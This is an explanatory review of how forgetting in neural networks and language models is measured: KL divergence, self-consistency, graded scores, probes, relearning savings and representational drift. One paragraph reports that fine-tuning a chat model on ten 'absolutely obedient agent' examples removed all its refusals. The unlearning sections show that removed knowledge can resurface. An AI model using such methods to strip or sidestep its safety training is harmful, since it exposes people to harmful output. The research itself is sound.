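Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is the best evidence for the claim, because the researchers deliberately changed the distance and forgetting changed with it. It also explains the advantage of reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own answers, outputs it was already likely to produce.

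The relation was looser in their language models, with an R² of 0.71, which they attribute to noise in the estimates. They do not know why a large shift on a new task damages old ones, or whether the relation holds for the largest models.

*Retaining by Doing*, first released a month later in October 2025, also traces the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on the model's own answers. But it found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across all its models, methods and tasks. A straight line with that correlation explains 27% of the variation. The table gives its results for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, with the KL divergence first and then the average drop on other tasks in points:

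| New task | Supervised, on the starting model's own correct answers | Supervised, on a larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| General knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

Reinforcement learning has the smallest KL divergence and the least forgetting in every row. But between the two supervised methods, the one with the larger KL divergence forgot less on two of the three tasks. The same happened on two of three tasks with Llama-3.2-1B.

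Comparisons between rows work even less well. Reinforcement learning on puzzles produced a KL divergence of 34.9 and a loss of 0.9 points, while supervised training on general knowledge produced a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14 points. This is probably because KL divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so tasks with long answers produce large values. Pooling tasks with different answer lengths would weaken the overall correlation even if the correlation within each task were strong. Length cannot explain the reversals within a row, but noise might, since each KL estimate is based on 100 examples.

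Later tests are also mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on one dataset, but often a negative one on another. Each correlation is based on only six data points. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compares two ways of training a model on arithmetic puzzles. With evolution strategies, which try out random changes to the weights, accuracy on an older task fell as KL grew. With GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, there was no such association.

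Some researchers already use KL divergence as a proxy for forgetting. *GFT* (2026), which proposes a new fine-tuning method, uses it alongside ordinary benchmarks. The evidence supports using KL divergence as a warning sign that takes little compute when comparing runs of one model on one task, but not setting a fixed threshold above which a model has forgotten too much. A low value also doesn't replace testing the abilities that matter.

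### When a change of belief is not forgetting

Neither loss nor KL divergence shows whether a change was justified. Sanati and colleagues set four requirements for a better measure:

- It should track the loss of learned information over time.
- It should not depend on whether the answers are correct, or count justified changes of belief.
- It should cover everything the system could do, including handling examples it never saw in training.
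- It should describe the learner and not its surroundings.

The second requirement is the hardest to meet. A learner that has seen a coin land heads ten times in a row and then sees a tail will lower its estimate of the chance of heads, but the ten heads still count because the new estimate combines all eleven flips. Another learner might lower its estimate by throwing away the first ten flips. We can't distinguish the two cases by comparing the estimates before and after the tail. A measure that counted every revision as forgetting would penalize any learning.

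Sanati and colleagues' solution is to train the learner on data it generates from its own predictions. Such data contains nothing new, so on average it should leave the predictions unchanged. They call this property self-consistency.

For example, a Bayesian learner, which updates by the rules of probability, starts with no information about a coin's bias and gives heads a probability of 1/2. That probability rises to 2/3 after a head and falls to 1/3 after a tail. The learner gave each outcome a probability of 1/2, so the average updated probability is still 1/2. The probability it gives to two heads in a row also stays the same on average, at 1/3.

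Suppose a learner puts the probability of heads at 0.7 and moves its estimate halfway toward each new result. One made-up flip moves the estimate to 0.85 or 0.35. The average of these, weighted by the learner's own probabilities, is still 0.7, so comparing forecasts of a single flip would show no change. But the probability of two heads in a row rises from 0.49 to an average of 0.54. The definition compares forecasts of whole future sequences so that it can detect this disturbance to what the learner knew.

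The k-step propensity to forget at time t is

Γₖ(t) = D(q ‖ qₖ*),

where q is the learner's forecast before the test, qₖ* is its average forecast after k updates on self-generated data, and D is a measure of distance such as KL divergence.

Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian updating has a propensity of zero for every k and t, even when the learner's assumptions about the world are wrong. The learner's parameters still change with each observation, so a change in parameters is not in itself forgetting. The only other rule they know of with this property is never updating, and they leave open whether there are others. The proof does not cover the approximations that people use in practice, which can forget.

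The researchers found some forgetting in all their experiments with ordinary neural network training, even when the task never changed. On a set of small photographs, the more accurate types of network were more prone to forget than simpler ones. The researchers conclude that some forgetting helps such networks learn efficiently.

Unlike the accuracy matrix, the measure shows how easily further updates would disturb a model at one moment. Testers usually want to know what months of actual training have destroyed, and a low propensity in June would not show whether the assistant still knows January's grocery budget. The definition also has some surprising consequences. In one of Sanati and colleagues' thought experiments, a classifier reverses all its answers at every step, and they conclude that it forgets nothing.

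The measure takes a lot of computation. The tester makes several copies of the model, trains each for k steps on its own outputs, averages their forecasts and compares the result with the original forecast. With 10 copies and 40 steps, one measurement takes 400 training updates. Repeating it every 100 steps would add four times the computation of the training itself.

A language model can at least generate its own data easily. But nobody can list all the texts it might write, so the tester would have to estimate the distance from samples. Comparing only one prediction at a time would take less computation, but it could miss forgetting like that of the second coin learner. Sanati and colleagues tested small networks and no language models, so the measure's accuracy and computing requirements at the scale of language models are unknown.

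### Grading wrong answers

A less demanding improvement is to get more information from existing tests. *The Gentle Collapse* (Anwar, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two image classifiers that misclassify the same picture. The correct answer is the first of four classes. Model A gives the classes probabilities of 0.48, 0.49, 0.02 and 0.01, while model B gives them 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.15. Both have zero accuracy on this picture, although A gave the correct class almost as high a probability as the class it chose.

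The six proposed scores run from 0 to 1, and higher values mean less forgetting. In the table, p is the probability given to the correct class, m is the highest probability given to any class, r is the rank of the correct class and C is the number of classes.

| Score | Formula for one picture | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion margin | 1 + p − m | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| True-label rank | 1 − (r − 1)/(C − 1) | 0.67 | 0 |
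| Logarithmic rank | 1 − ln r / ln C | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reciprocal rank | (C − r)/[(C − 1)r] | 0.33 | 0 |
| True-label confidence | p | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Normalized KL | 1 − min(−ln p, ln C)/ln C | 0.47 | 0 |

Anwar and colleagues tested the scores on a network that learned 100 classes of photographs in five groups of 20. In the 31 measurements where accuracy on a class was zero, the middle half of the confusion margins ranged from 0.32 to 0.50, and the middle half of the true-label ranks from 0.60 to 0.76. The two scores based directly on p were almost as uninformative as accuracy, with true-label confidence mostly between 0 and 0.01.

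They take the spread as a sign that some classes were less thoroughly forgotten than others, but it could have other explanations. When p is close to zero, the confusion margin is almost 1 − m, so it mainly reflects how confident the network was in its wrong answers. Classes that the network had not yet learned may also inflate the ranks. If those classes rank lowest, the class that ranks last among the 40 learned so far still scores 0.61.

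The scores were more clearly useful during training. Anwar and colleagues used recent trends in each score to decide which old classes to retrain the network on. With a window of three passes through the data, final accuracy was 34.8% using trends in accuracy and 41.1% using trends in logarithmic rank. Trends in ordinary loss also gave 41.1%, so the benefit came from using a graded score rather than from the new formulas.

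All of this evidence comes from image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and several may be acceptable, so a rank or margin is harder to interpret. Multiple-choice questions are the closest to image classification because they also have a fixed list of answers.

*The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026) reports a related measurement on a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned over several rounds on short passages of textbook prose. The overlap between its written answers and the reference answers rose from 0.29 to 0.51, while its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 70.9% to 67.9%. The model also became less likely to reply with one of the four answer letters, whose total probability fell from 100% to between 85% and 91% across the rounds.

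## Is the knowledge gone or only out of reach?

A model that stops giving a correct answer may still store the information behind it. In the grocery example, the fine-tuning on travel bookings may have erased the $400 from the weights, or it may only have made $350 more likely. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) calls the second case spurious forgetting. Because the model still has the knowledge, a short refresher can restore the correct answer, whereas the model's makers would have to teach an erased fact again.

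Researchers have four main ways to tell whether knowledge is gone or only out of reach. They ask the question differently, retrain the model on part of the old material and test it on the rest, measure how quickly it relearns, or try to read the information from its hidden states.

### Asking in another way

The easiest test is to change the prompt. In Harmon and colleagues' study, some apparent forgetting in code and mathematics models shrank when the prompt included worked examples. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Suhas Kotha and colleagues in which a different prompt restored lost capabilities.

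A correct answer shows that the model still has the information, provided that the prompt doesn't supply it or make it easy to guess. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the information is gone, because nobody can try every possible prompt, and another might work even after a hundred have failed. Deeb and Roger (2024) raise this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* for unlearning, which is training intended to remove selected knowledge from a model.

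### Retraining on part of the old material

Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They pretrained a language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of them, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people. This first task taught the model only how to answer questions using facts it already had. The second task covered 20,000 people who were new to the model.

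Within the first 150 training steps on the second task, accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers thought it implausible that so much knowledge could vanish so quickly. They fine-tuned copies of the model saved throughout its training on half of the first task's data, then tested them on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100% on the unseen half. Even a copy from the end of the second task scored 96% after fine-tuning, compared with about 20% for the model without it. Differences in scoring cannot explain this recovery, because the fine-tuned copies had to get the whole answer right, while the model without fine-tuning only had to get the first token right.

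This result is convincing because the test used the half of the invented people left out of the retraining. One person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so the retraining could not have taught the model the test answers. It could only have restored the model's ability to apply its knowledge to the task, which Zheng and colleagues call task alignment.

Their safety experiment is weaker evidence. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat resisted every harmful request in a test, but none after fine-tuning on ten examples that cast it as an "absolutely obedient agent". After further fine-tuning on ten refusals, it resisted about 99% of them. But refusing is a general habit, and ten examples might be enough to teach it to a model that never had it.

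Real facts are rarely as independent as invented birthdays. Deeb and Roger therefore required that retraining on some of the facts not improve a model's score on the others if it had never learned either group. They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, using material such as the years of major 20th-century events. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. For facts from pretraining, this restored at least 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model with no knowledge would guess some of them right, so 88% somewhat overstates the share of facts that survived.

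A failed recovery does not prove erasure, because the result depends on the retraining material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model unlearn ten fictitious authors and then asked for their full names. Retraining on name questions about other authors brought the missing names back. Retraining on other questions about the same ten authors worked less well, even though that material could contain the missing names. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, retraining on the questions about the ten authors recovered nothing, while retraining on the similarly worded name questions succeeded after a few updates. A tester who tried only the first set would have concluded that the names were gone.

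### Relearning faster than a beginner

In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used relearning to detect memories that recall tests miss. If someone relearns a forgotten list faster than they learn a new one, some of the old learning must remain. Psychologists call this difference in learning speed "savings".

Applying this to a language model requires a baseline because, as Deeb and Roger point out, a model that relearns a fact in four steps may have kept it, or the fact may be easy to learn. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, provides one by giving the same model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, different histories with the same invented fact. In the example below, the fact is that Myrorak's element is zoridium.

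| History | Training statements |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium; Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha; Dalooq's element is zoridium |
| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium; Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

The control model had seen both names, but never together. Each fact took every role in separate runs, so Zhou could compare the same fact across roles. Zhou then trained all the models on a stream of about 3,000 new facts. After 100 steps of that training, Zhou retrained them on two sentences that stated the correct fact.

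The score was the log-odds of the correct answer, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is its probability among eight possible answers. Averaged over five points in the first 16 updates, the log-odds rose by 0.177 nats more in the learned history than in the control, and the difference was positive in all three runs. The wrong history gave no advantage over the control (−0.002 nats), which suggests that practice with the question does not explain the savings. But this comparison is imperfect because the wrong answer may also have slowed relearning.

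The effect is small. Earlier learning saved about 0.69 of an update, or 18% of the 3.7 to 4.0 updates that a completely new fact needed to reach a probability of 90%. The new facts came from a separate set, so this percentage is less certain than the comparison within facts.

The forgetting was also only partial. When relearning began, the log-odds were still about 0.4 nats higher in the learned history than in the control. The savings remained after Zhou adjusted for this head start, but the adjustment may not remove all of its effect. One attempt to force complete forgetting made the two histories nearly equal, but only by damaging the model so badly that it stopped working. The experiment shows savings for facts that had become harder to recall, but does not establish whether savings exist for facts that a model has completely forgotten.

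### Reading the hidden states

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something, such as the subject of a photograph, from a network's hidden states. The tester freezes the network and trains only the probe. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that an image network's accuracy on its first task fell from 77% to 59% after it learned another. A linear probe trained on its hidden states still reached 76% on that first task. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) defines representation forgetting as the drop in probe accuracy between two points in training.

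But the probe trains on labeled examples of the old task, so it may learn the task from scratch, using general features such as edges and textures that the network would have had even if it had never trained on that task.

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, therefore compare the loss with what the network gained from the task:

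relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy before the task).

Here are invented scores for a task with five classes, where random guessing gives 20%:

| | Before the task | Just after | Later | Drop in points | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own output | 20 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 100% |
| Linear probe | 60 | 75 | 61 | 14 | 93% |

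The 14-point drop in probe accuracy removes nearly all of the gain from training on the task. The probe scored 60% before the network had seen the task, and training added 15 points.

Hess and colleagues found this pattern in networks that learned 19 image tasks in a row. Except on the first few tasks, the hidden states lost almost everything they had gained. To explain the exceptions, they trained another network on the same sequence with one task left out. Later in the sequence, probes on the two networks reached almost the same accuracy on that task, so the knowledge that seemed to survive could also have come from the other tasks. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeats the main experiment on another image collection and finds the same quick return to the level before training.

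A probe can score well on a class that the network never learned. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a classifier retrained without one class never gave that class as its answer, yet a probe identified 45% of the class's images. For that network, 45% is therefore the baseline score for a probe when no knowledge of the class has been retained.

In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) trained a network on ten image tasks. It then scored 0% on the first task, while a probe reached 46.8%. They call the difference the accessibility gap and conclude that forgetting is mainly a loss of access. But they had no baseline from a network that had skipped the first task, and they give two different starting accuracies for that task, 54.8% and 63.0%. A probe on the network's first layer improved from 64.5% to 66.7% during the later training, which contained nothing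 from the first task. General features must account for at least this gain, and they may account for much of the accessibility gap.

Other image experiments suggest that forgotten knowledge is partly out of reach and partly erased. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), a linear correction to the hidden states restored most of the accuracy on an old task, and the remaining gap suggests that some information was gone.

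Probes can also miss knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs the hidden states on harmful prompts, even though some prompts can still draw out the knowledge. A low score therefore shows only that a simple classifier could not extract the information from the hidden states it was given.

### Forgetting that reverses itself

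Palit and colleagues found a case in which lost facts came back without a new prompt, a probe or retraining on old material. They trained a small Transformer, the usual network for language models, on two groups of 2,000 invented people. For each attribute, such as birthplace, they randomly split the possible answers into two lists, one for group A and one for group B. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people.

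When the new people's answers came from both lists, recall of both groups declined slowly. When the answers came only from the second list, group B stayed mostly intact at first, but recall of group A went through three phases:

- **Collapse:** Recall dropped quickly, before the model had learned the new facts.
- **Recovery:** Recall partly returned as the model learned them, although group A never reappeared in the training data.
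- **Erosion:** Recall then declined slowly and did not come back.

In one version of the network, recall of group A fell to 53% at step 30, rose to 93% and later fell back to 75%. In a simpler version without the usual feed-forward layers, recall fell to 12%.

The collapse happens because the facts share part of their representation. Questions about birthplaces are much alike apart from the name, so a weight change that helps with one person also affects the others. Palit and colleagues represent each question in a simplified model as

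k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e,

where μ is the part that all questions share, e is specific to one person, and α sets the size of the shared part. Two questions overlap by about α. An old fact's hidden state h therefore moves at a rate of roughly

dh/dt = −α δ,

where δ is the average error signal from the new facts. If the new answers come from both lists, the individual errors largely cancel. If they all come from the second list, the errors agree, and all the old hidden states move together in a direction that favors that list.

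Group A's answers then rank below answers from the second list, but their order within the first list barely changes. When accuracy was lowest in the simpler network, the model gave the correct answer for only 12% of group A's facts, but for 86% the correct answer still ranked highest among the answers on its own list. Random ranking would put it first only 1% to 2% of the time. This is strong evidence that the facts were still stored, because the test adds no information to the model.

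The recovery depends on normalization, a step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Suppose the part of a hidden state that is specific to one person has length 3. If the state contains nothing else, rescaling it to length 1 gives that part a length of 1. If a shared shift of length 4 is added at a right angle, the total length is 5, and rescaling shrinks the specific part to 0.6. A larger shift would shrink it further, leaving a smaller difference between one person and another.

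At first this helps the new facts, because their specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the right ones, the shift gets in the way, and training reduces it. In the simplified model, the shift s grows or shrinks according to the sign of

σ·m(shared) − s·m(specific),

where σ is the length of the specific part. Each m measures how strongly that part of the hidden state favors the correct new answers over the model's current predictions. Early on, m(specific) is negative, so the shift grows. Later, m(shared) is close to zero and m(specific) is positive, so the shift shrinks and group A's facts become readable again. Without normalization, the shift in the simplified model never shrank, and the old facts stayed lost.

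Changes specific to each person also build up during training, and nothing reverses them. They cause the erosion.

Palit and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how much the model's score for each possible answer had changed since the start of fine-tuning. For each attribute, they averaged the changes over all of group A's facts and subtracted that average from each fact's scores. In the version of the network where recall had fallen to 53%, the subtraction raised it to 99%. The average is the same for everyone, so subtracting it could not have supplied any one person's birthplace.

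### Removing one direction from each update

A pretrained language model is trained on far more varied text, so the shared shift is harder to isolate. Palit and colleagues looked for it in the weights of OLMo 2 1B. They tracked 422 facts, 87% of which the model recalled before fine-tuning. One set of new facts covered invented people with randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. Another covered real products and their manufacturers.

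For each weight matrix, the researchers subtracted the original weights from the current ones. Any such table of changes is a sum of simple patterns, each with a single direction, and they removed the largest pattern. It accounted for about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. As a control, they removed a random pattern of the same size. The table gives recall in percent:

| New facts | Training steps | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, largest pattern removed | Old facts, random pattern removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, largest pattern removed |
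|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 | 100 | 66 |

Removing the largest pattern restored most of the lost recall, while removing the random pattern made no difference. But removing the largest pattern also erased much of the new learning, so it may have just returned the model to an earlier stage. To check, the researchers compared edited and ordinary models that recalled the same number of new facts. With real products, when both models recalled 66% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 79% of the old ones and the ordinary model recalled 72%.

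The edit restores part of the original weights, so on its own it cannot prove that the fine-tuned model still contained the facts. The ranking test in the small Transformer does not have this weakness. Together, the two results are good evidence of hidden knowledge, although the language-model evidence comes from a single model.

When the new facts were about real products, continued training never brought the old facts back. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product gives a clue to its manufacturer, as a car model does to a carmaker. The shared shift would then keep helping the model learn, so training would not reverse it. This explanation still needs a direct test, because the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways. Removing one pattern per matrix brought back many old facts that further training had not, so waiting for recovery is an unreliable way to tell whether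 knowledge is gone.

### How long hidden knowledge lasts

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how long knowledge survives after a model stops using it. They built an artificial language in which one symbol expands into two, each of those into two more, and so on through four levels, producing 16-token sentences. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions, much like synonyms. They pretrained a Transformer on the full grammar, then fine-tuned it on sentences that used only three of the six expansions and introduced no new rules.

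The generation probe counted how often the model used the deleted rules when writing sentences, which was half the time at the start. The representation probe replaced one part of a sentence with a deleted synonym and compared the model's hidden states before and after the swap. A similarity near 1 means the model still treats the two versions as equivalent. This is like checking whether someone who has stopped writing "couch" still understands it to mean "sofa".

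As another check, the researchers trained a linear probe only on sentences with kept rules, then tested it on sentences with deleted rules. This avoids the main problem with ordinary probes, because the probe could not have learned the deleted rules during its own training.

The model soon almost stopped using the deleted rules in the text it wrote, and the lower levels of the grammar changed first. The similarity stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. Between these two changes, the model could still use deleted rules that appeared in its context to predict the end of a sentence.

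The two changes also responded differently to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Adam, a common training algorithm, makes each step about as large as the learning rate η. If successive steps push a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they fluctuate at random, it moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance D is therefore

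- D/η for a steady push
- (D/η)² for random movement.

Luo and colleagues compared learning rates (η) of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. Suppressing the deleted rules took time proportional to 1/η, and losing their representations took time proportional to 1/η². This fits a steady push against the deleted rules, followed by a slow build-up of random weight changes that degrades the representations. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression would take 10 times as many steps, but the representations would last 100 times as long. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned at a rate of only 0.000005, which may help explain why so much knowledge survived in their model.

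Two further experiments support this account. In one, the researchers changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The use of deleted rules levelled off at a low value, but their representations decayed as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay. In the other, a strong enough pull toward the original weights preserved the representations without slowing the suppression.

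### When the diagnostics disagree

Some of the tests can be misleading. Luo and colleagues gave the same networks the first half of a sentence, which often contained deleted rules, and let them write the rest. The networks almost always continued with kept rules, even while their representations of the deleted rules were intact, so this test alone would have suggested that the deleted rules were gone.

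Relearning times were misleading in a different way, since they could make intact knowledge look erased. The researchers retrained saved copies on the full grammar and counted the steps until the deleted rules returned. The count began to rise while the linear probe was still near its maximum. Longer fine-tuning had made the deleted rules less and less likely, so reversing the suppression took more steps even though the knowledge was intact. The rules at the lowest level always took longer to relearn than a new network took to learn them. At the higher levels, relearning was much faster than starting from scratch until the representations decayed, after which only the top level kept an advantage. These relearning results, which come from a single run, suggest that fast relearning is good evidence of surviving knowledge if there is a suitable baseline, but slow relearning is poor evidence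 of erasure.

The researchers also tested natural language by training a small model, with about 34 million parameters, on passages that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuning it on English alone. Its French output stopped well before step 100, but its hidden states continued to distinguish real French sentences from shuffled ones until about step 100, then rapidly lost the distinction.

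Relearning showed the same pattern. When bilingual training resumed after 100 steps of English, French returned almost immediately. After 1,000 or more steps, relearning French took nearly as long as learning it for the first time in a model trained only on English. An English-only model is the right baseline because knowing English already makes French easier to learn. Results were similar for English and Turkish, which have less grammar in common.

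The evidence for larger models is more limited. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use one style of code formatting instead of several. They saw a similar delay between the change in output and the change in hidden states, but only in some cases.

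## How far have internal representations moved, and does it matter?

The term "representational drift" comes from brain recordings in which neural activity changed while the animal's behavior stayed the same. In a language model, hidden states can drift without changing any answers. Drift can also accompany the loss of an ability, and it can continue long after the model has stopped using that ability. These possibilities make the distance between old and new hidden states hard to interpret, even though it is easy to compute.

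### Measuring the distance

The tester runs the same inputs through the old and the new model and records the hidden states at the same layer and the same token. The most direct measure is relative drift, which Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, defines as

r = √(Σ‖h′ − h‖² / Σ‖h‖²),

where h is the old hidden state, h′ is the new one, ‖h‖ is the length of h, and both sums run over the inputs. A drift of 100% means that the hidden states moved, overall, by as much as their own length.

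Cosine distance ignores length:

1 − average of (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖).

The two measures are closely related. For a single input, let ρ be the new length divided by the old one, and let c be the cosine of the angle. Then

‖h′ − h‖² / ‖h‖² = (ρ − 1)² + 2ρ(1 − c).

The first term is the change in length and the second is the change in direction. If the length stays the same, a cosine distance of 5% corresponds to a relative drift of 32%, and 11% corresponds to 47%. Readers comparing figures from two studies have to check which measure each one used.

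Linear CKA, short for centered kernel alignment, compares how the inputs lie relative to one another. The tester puts the old hidden states in a table X and the new ones in a table Y, with one row per input, and subtracts each column's average. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, give the formula as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ now stands for the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score is 1 when the inputs keep the same arrangement and falls toward 0 as the two arrangements lose their resemblance.

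### Changes that CKA does not register

Suppose that a model's hidden states consist of just two numbers, and that its output head scores the answer $400 by the first number and $350 by the second. For the question about the grocery budget the hidden state is (2, 1), so $400 wins by 2 to 1. Further training then changes every hidden state in one of three ways, while the head stays the same:

| Change to every hidden state | New state for this question | Relative drift | Cosine distance | CKA | Answer |
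|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90 degrees | (−1, 2) | 141% | 1.00 | 1 | $350 |
| Doubling | (4, 2) | 100% | 0.00 | 1 | $400 |
| Adding 2 to the second number | (2, 3) | 89% | 0.13 | 1 | $350 |

For the rotation, ρ is 1 and c is 0, so the squared drift is 2 and the relative drift is √2, or 141%. CKA stays at 1 in all three rows because the inputs keep their arrangement relative to one another.

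Ignoring rotations makes sense for comparing two separately trained networks, because the first number in one network's hidden state has no connection with the first number in the other's. It makes less sense for two checkpoints of one model whose head still reads the first number as $400. If training had rotated the head as well, the answer would have stayed $400, and a CKA of 1 would have been the right result.

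The third row resembles the collapse that Palit and colleagues described, in which the hidden states of old facts all moved together toward the wrong list of answers. CKA subtracts the column averages before comparing representations, which removes such a shared shift, so it could stay close to 1 while recall collapses.

Relative drift can also be misleading. Suppose every hidden state has a third number, always 100, that the head ignores. Rotating the first two numbers by 90 degrees still changes the answer to $350, but the relative drift is only 3%, because the movement is small compared with the constant part.

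### How much movement a correct token can survive

Wu derives an exact condition for when drift changes the model's next token. The output head stores a list of weights for each token. It multiplies the weights by the hidden state, position by position, and adds up the results to get the token's score. Let a be the correct token's weights minus those of a competitor, and let the margin m be the correct token's score minus the competitor's. If the head does not change and the hidden state moves by e = h′ − h, then

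new margin = m + a · e.

The competitor overtakes when the hidden state moves farther toward it than the distance from the old hidden state to the point where the two tokens tie. The movement toward the competitor is −(a · e)/‖a‖, and the distance to the tie is m/‖a‖.

In the grocery example, the margin is 1 and the state is 0.71 from a tie. The rotation moves the state 2.83 toward $350, and adding 2 to the second number moves it 1.41 in the same direction. Both moves are larger than 0.71, so both change the answer. Doubling moves the state 0.71 away from $350 and widens the margin to 2. Adding 10 to both numbers would be a relative drift of 632%, but the margin would stay at 1.

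If a hidden state moves less than its distance to the nearest point where another token's score ties with the top token's, the top token cannot change, whichever direction the state moves. The nearest tie is not always with the second-highest-scoring token, because the distance depends on how much the two tokens' weights differ as well as on the gap between their scores.

This result follows from arithmetic alone, but it covers only one token after a fixed text. Once one token in a generated answer changes, the model continues from different text and the old margins no longer apply. If fine-tuning also changes the head, the new margin includes another term for the effect of the new weights on the old hidden state.

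### Teaching one model seven languages

Wu measured drift in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 48-layer language model, while teaching it to inflect words in seven languages one after another. The languages were Northern Sami, Navajo, Armenian, Gulf Arabic, Albanian, Macedonian and Amharic, with 5,000 training examples for each. Three copies of the model received the same examples in the same order but stored what they learned in different places.

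In the first copy, Wu trained only part of the model's N-gram memory, a table of 320 million rows that the model looks up by the last two or three tokens of the text. Wu updated the rows that the model looked up for the new examples, which came to 0.21% of the table over all seven languages, and froze the rest of the model. In the second copy, which Wu calls shared LoRA, Wu kept training the same set of added weights through all seven languages. In the third, merged LoRA, Wu trained a new set for each language and merged it into the model's own weights before starting the next. The output head stayed frozen in all three.

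To measure general drift, Wu used 128 math problems and 64 programming problems, which had nothing to do with the languages, and compared the final hidden states with those of the original model:

| After seven languages | N-gram memory | Shared LoRA | Merged LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative drift, math | 26% | 97% | 64% |
| Relative drift, programming | 15% | 39% | 35% |
| CKA, math | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
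| CKA, programming | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Change in loss on model solutions to the math problems, nats | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Math problems solved, out of 128 (71 before training) | 68 | 32 | 94 |

On the math problems, shared LoRA moved the hidden states furthest, but merged LoRA had by far the lowest CKA. Changes in their length cannot explain much of this, because changes in direction accounted for more than 96% of the squared drift in every case. Presumably, more of the movement under shared LoRA was a rotation or a shift common to all of the hidden states, which CKA ignores.

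The averages also hide large differences between inputs. With N-gram memory, drift was below 13.5% for half of the math problems but above 58% for one in twenty. Drift varies by layer and token as well. Under shared LoRA, drift on math peaked at 139% in layer 36. At the final hidden state, it was 97% for the last token of the problem but 50% to 63% at points within the solution.

Drift poorly predicted how well the model did mathematics. Merged LoRA drifted by 64% and solved 23 more problems than the original model. Shared LoRA solved 39 fewer than the original, although its loss on the written solutions improved the most. The scores mostly reflect whether the grading software could find a final answer in each solution. It found none in 56 of the original model's solutions, 59 with N-gram memory, 96 with shared LoRA and 33 with merged LoRA. No model had more than one wrong answer among those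 the software found.

Margins also need careful interpretation, because a solution can start with a different word and still be right. For ten of the math problems, the original model's top choice was the token that began the written solution. The merged LoRA model ranked a different token first in all ten cases, yet it became better at solving the problems overall.

### Does drift level off?

With N-gram memory, drift on the math problems reached 25% after the first language and then stayed between 21% and 26%. With shared LoRA, drift rose from 46% to 97%, with some dips. With merged LoRA, it started at 45%, peaked at 76% after the fifth language and ended at 64%.

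How much drift accumulates depends on the directions of successive changes. Changes in the same direction add up, so four equal changes produce four times the drift of one. If the changes are at right angles to each other, the squares of their sizes add up, so four equal changes produce only twice the drift of one. Changes in opposite directions cancel. If the seven changes in the N-gram copy had been at right angles, its drift on math would have reached 69%. It reached only 26%, so the change from each new language must have undone much of the earlier change.

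Wu concludes that the memory table's effect on general abilities is bounded and recommends it as the only place to store new knowledge in a model that keeps learning. Seven languages are too few to establish a bound, and the comparison favors the table because the N-gram copy learned less. Just after training on Northern Sami, it got 13 of 64 test words right, compared with 32 and 31 for the LoRA copies. After all seven languages, its accuracy was 57%, compared with 66% for shared LoRA and 69% for merged LoRA. It would be fairer to compare the copies at equal accuracy on the new languages.

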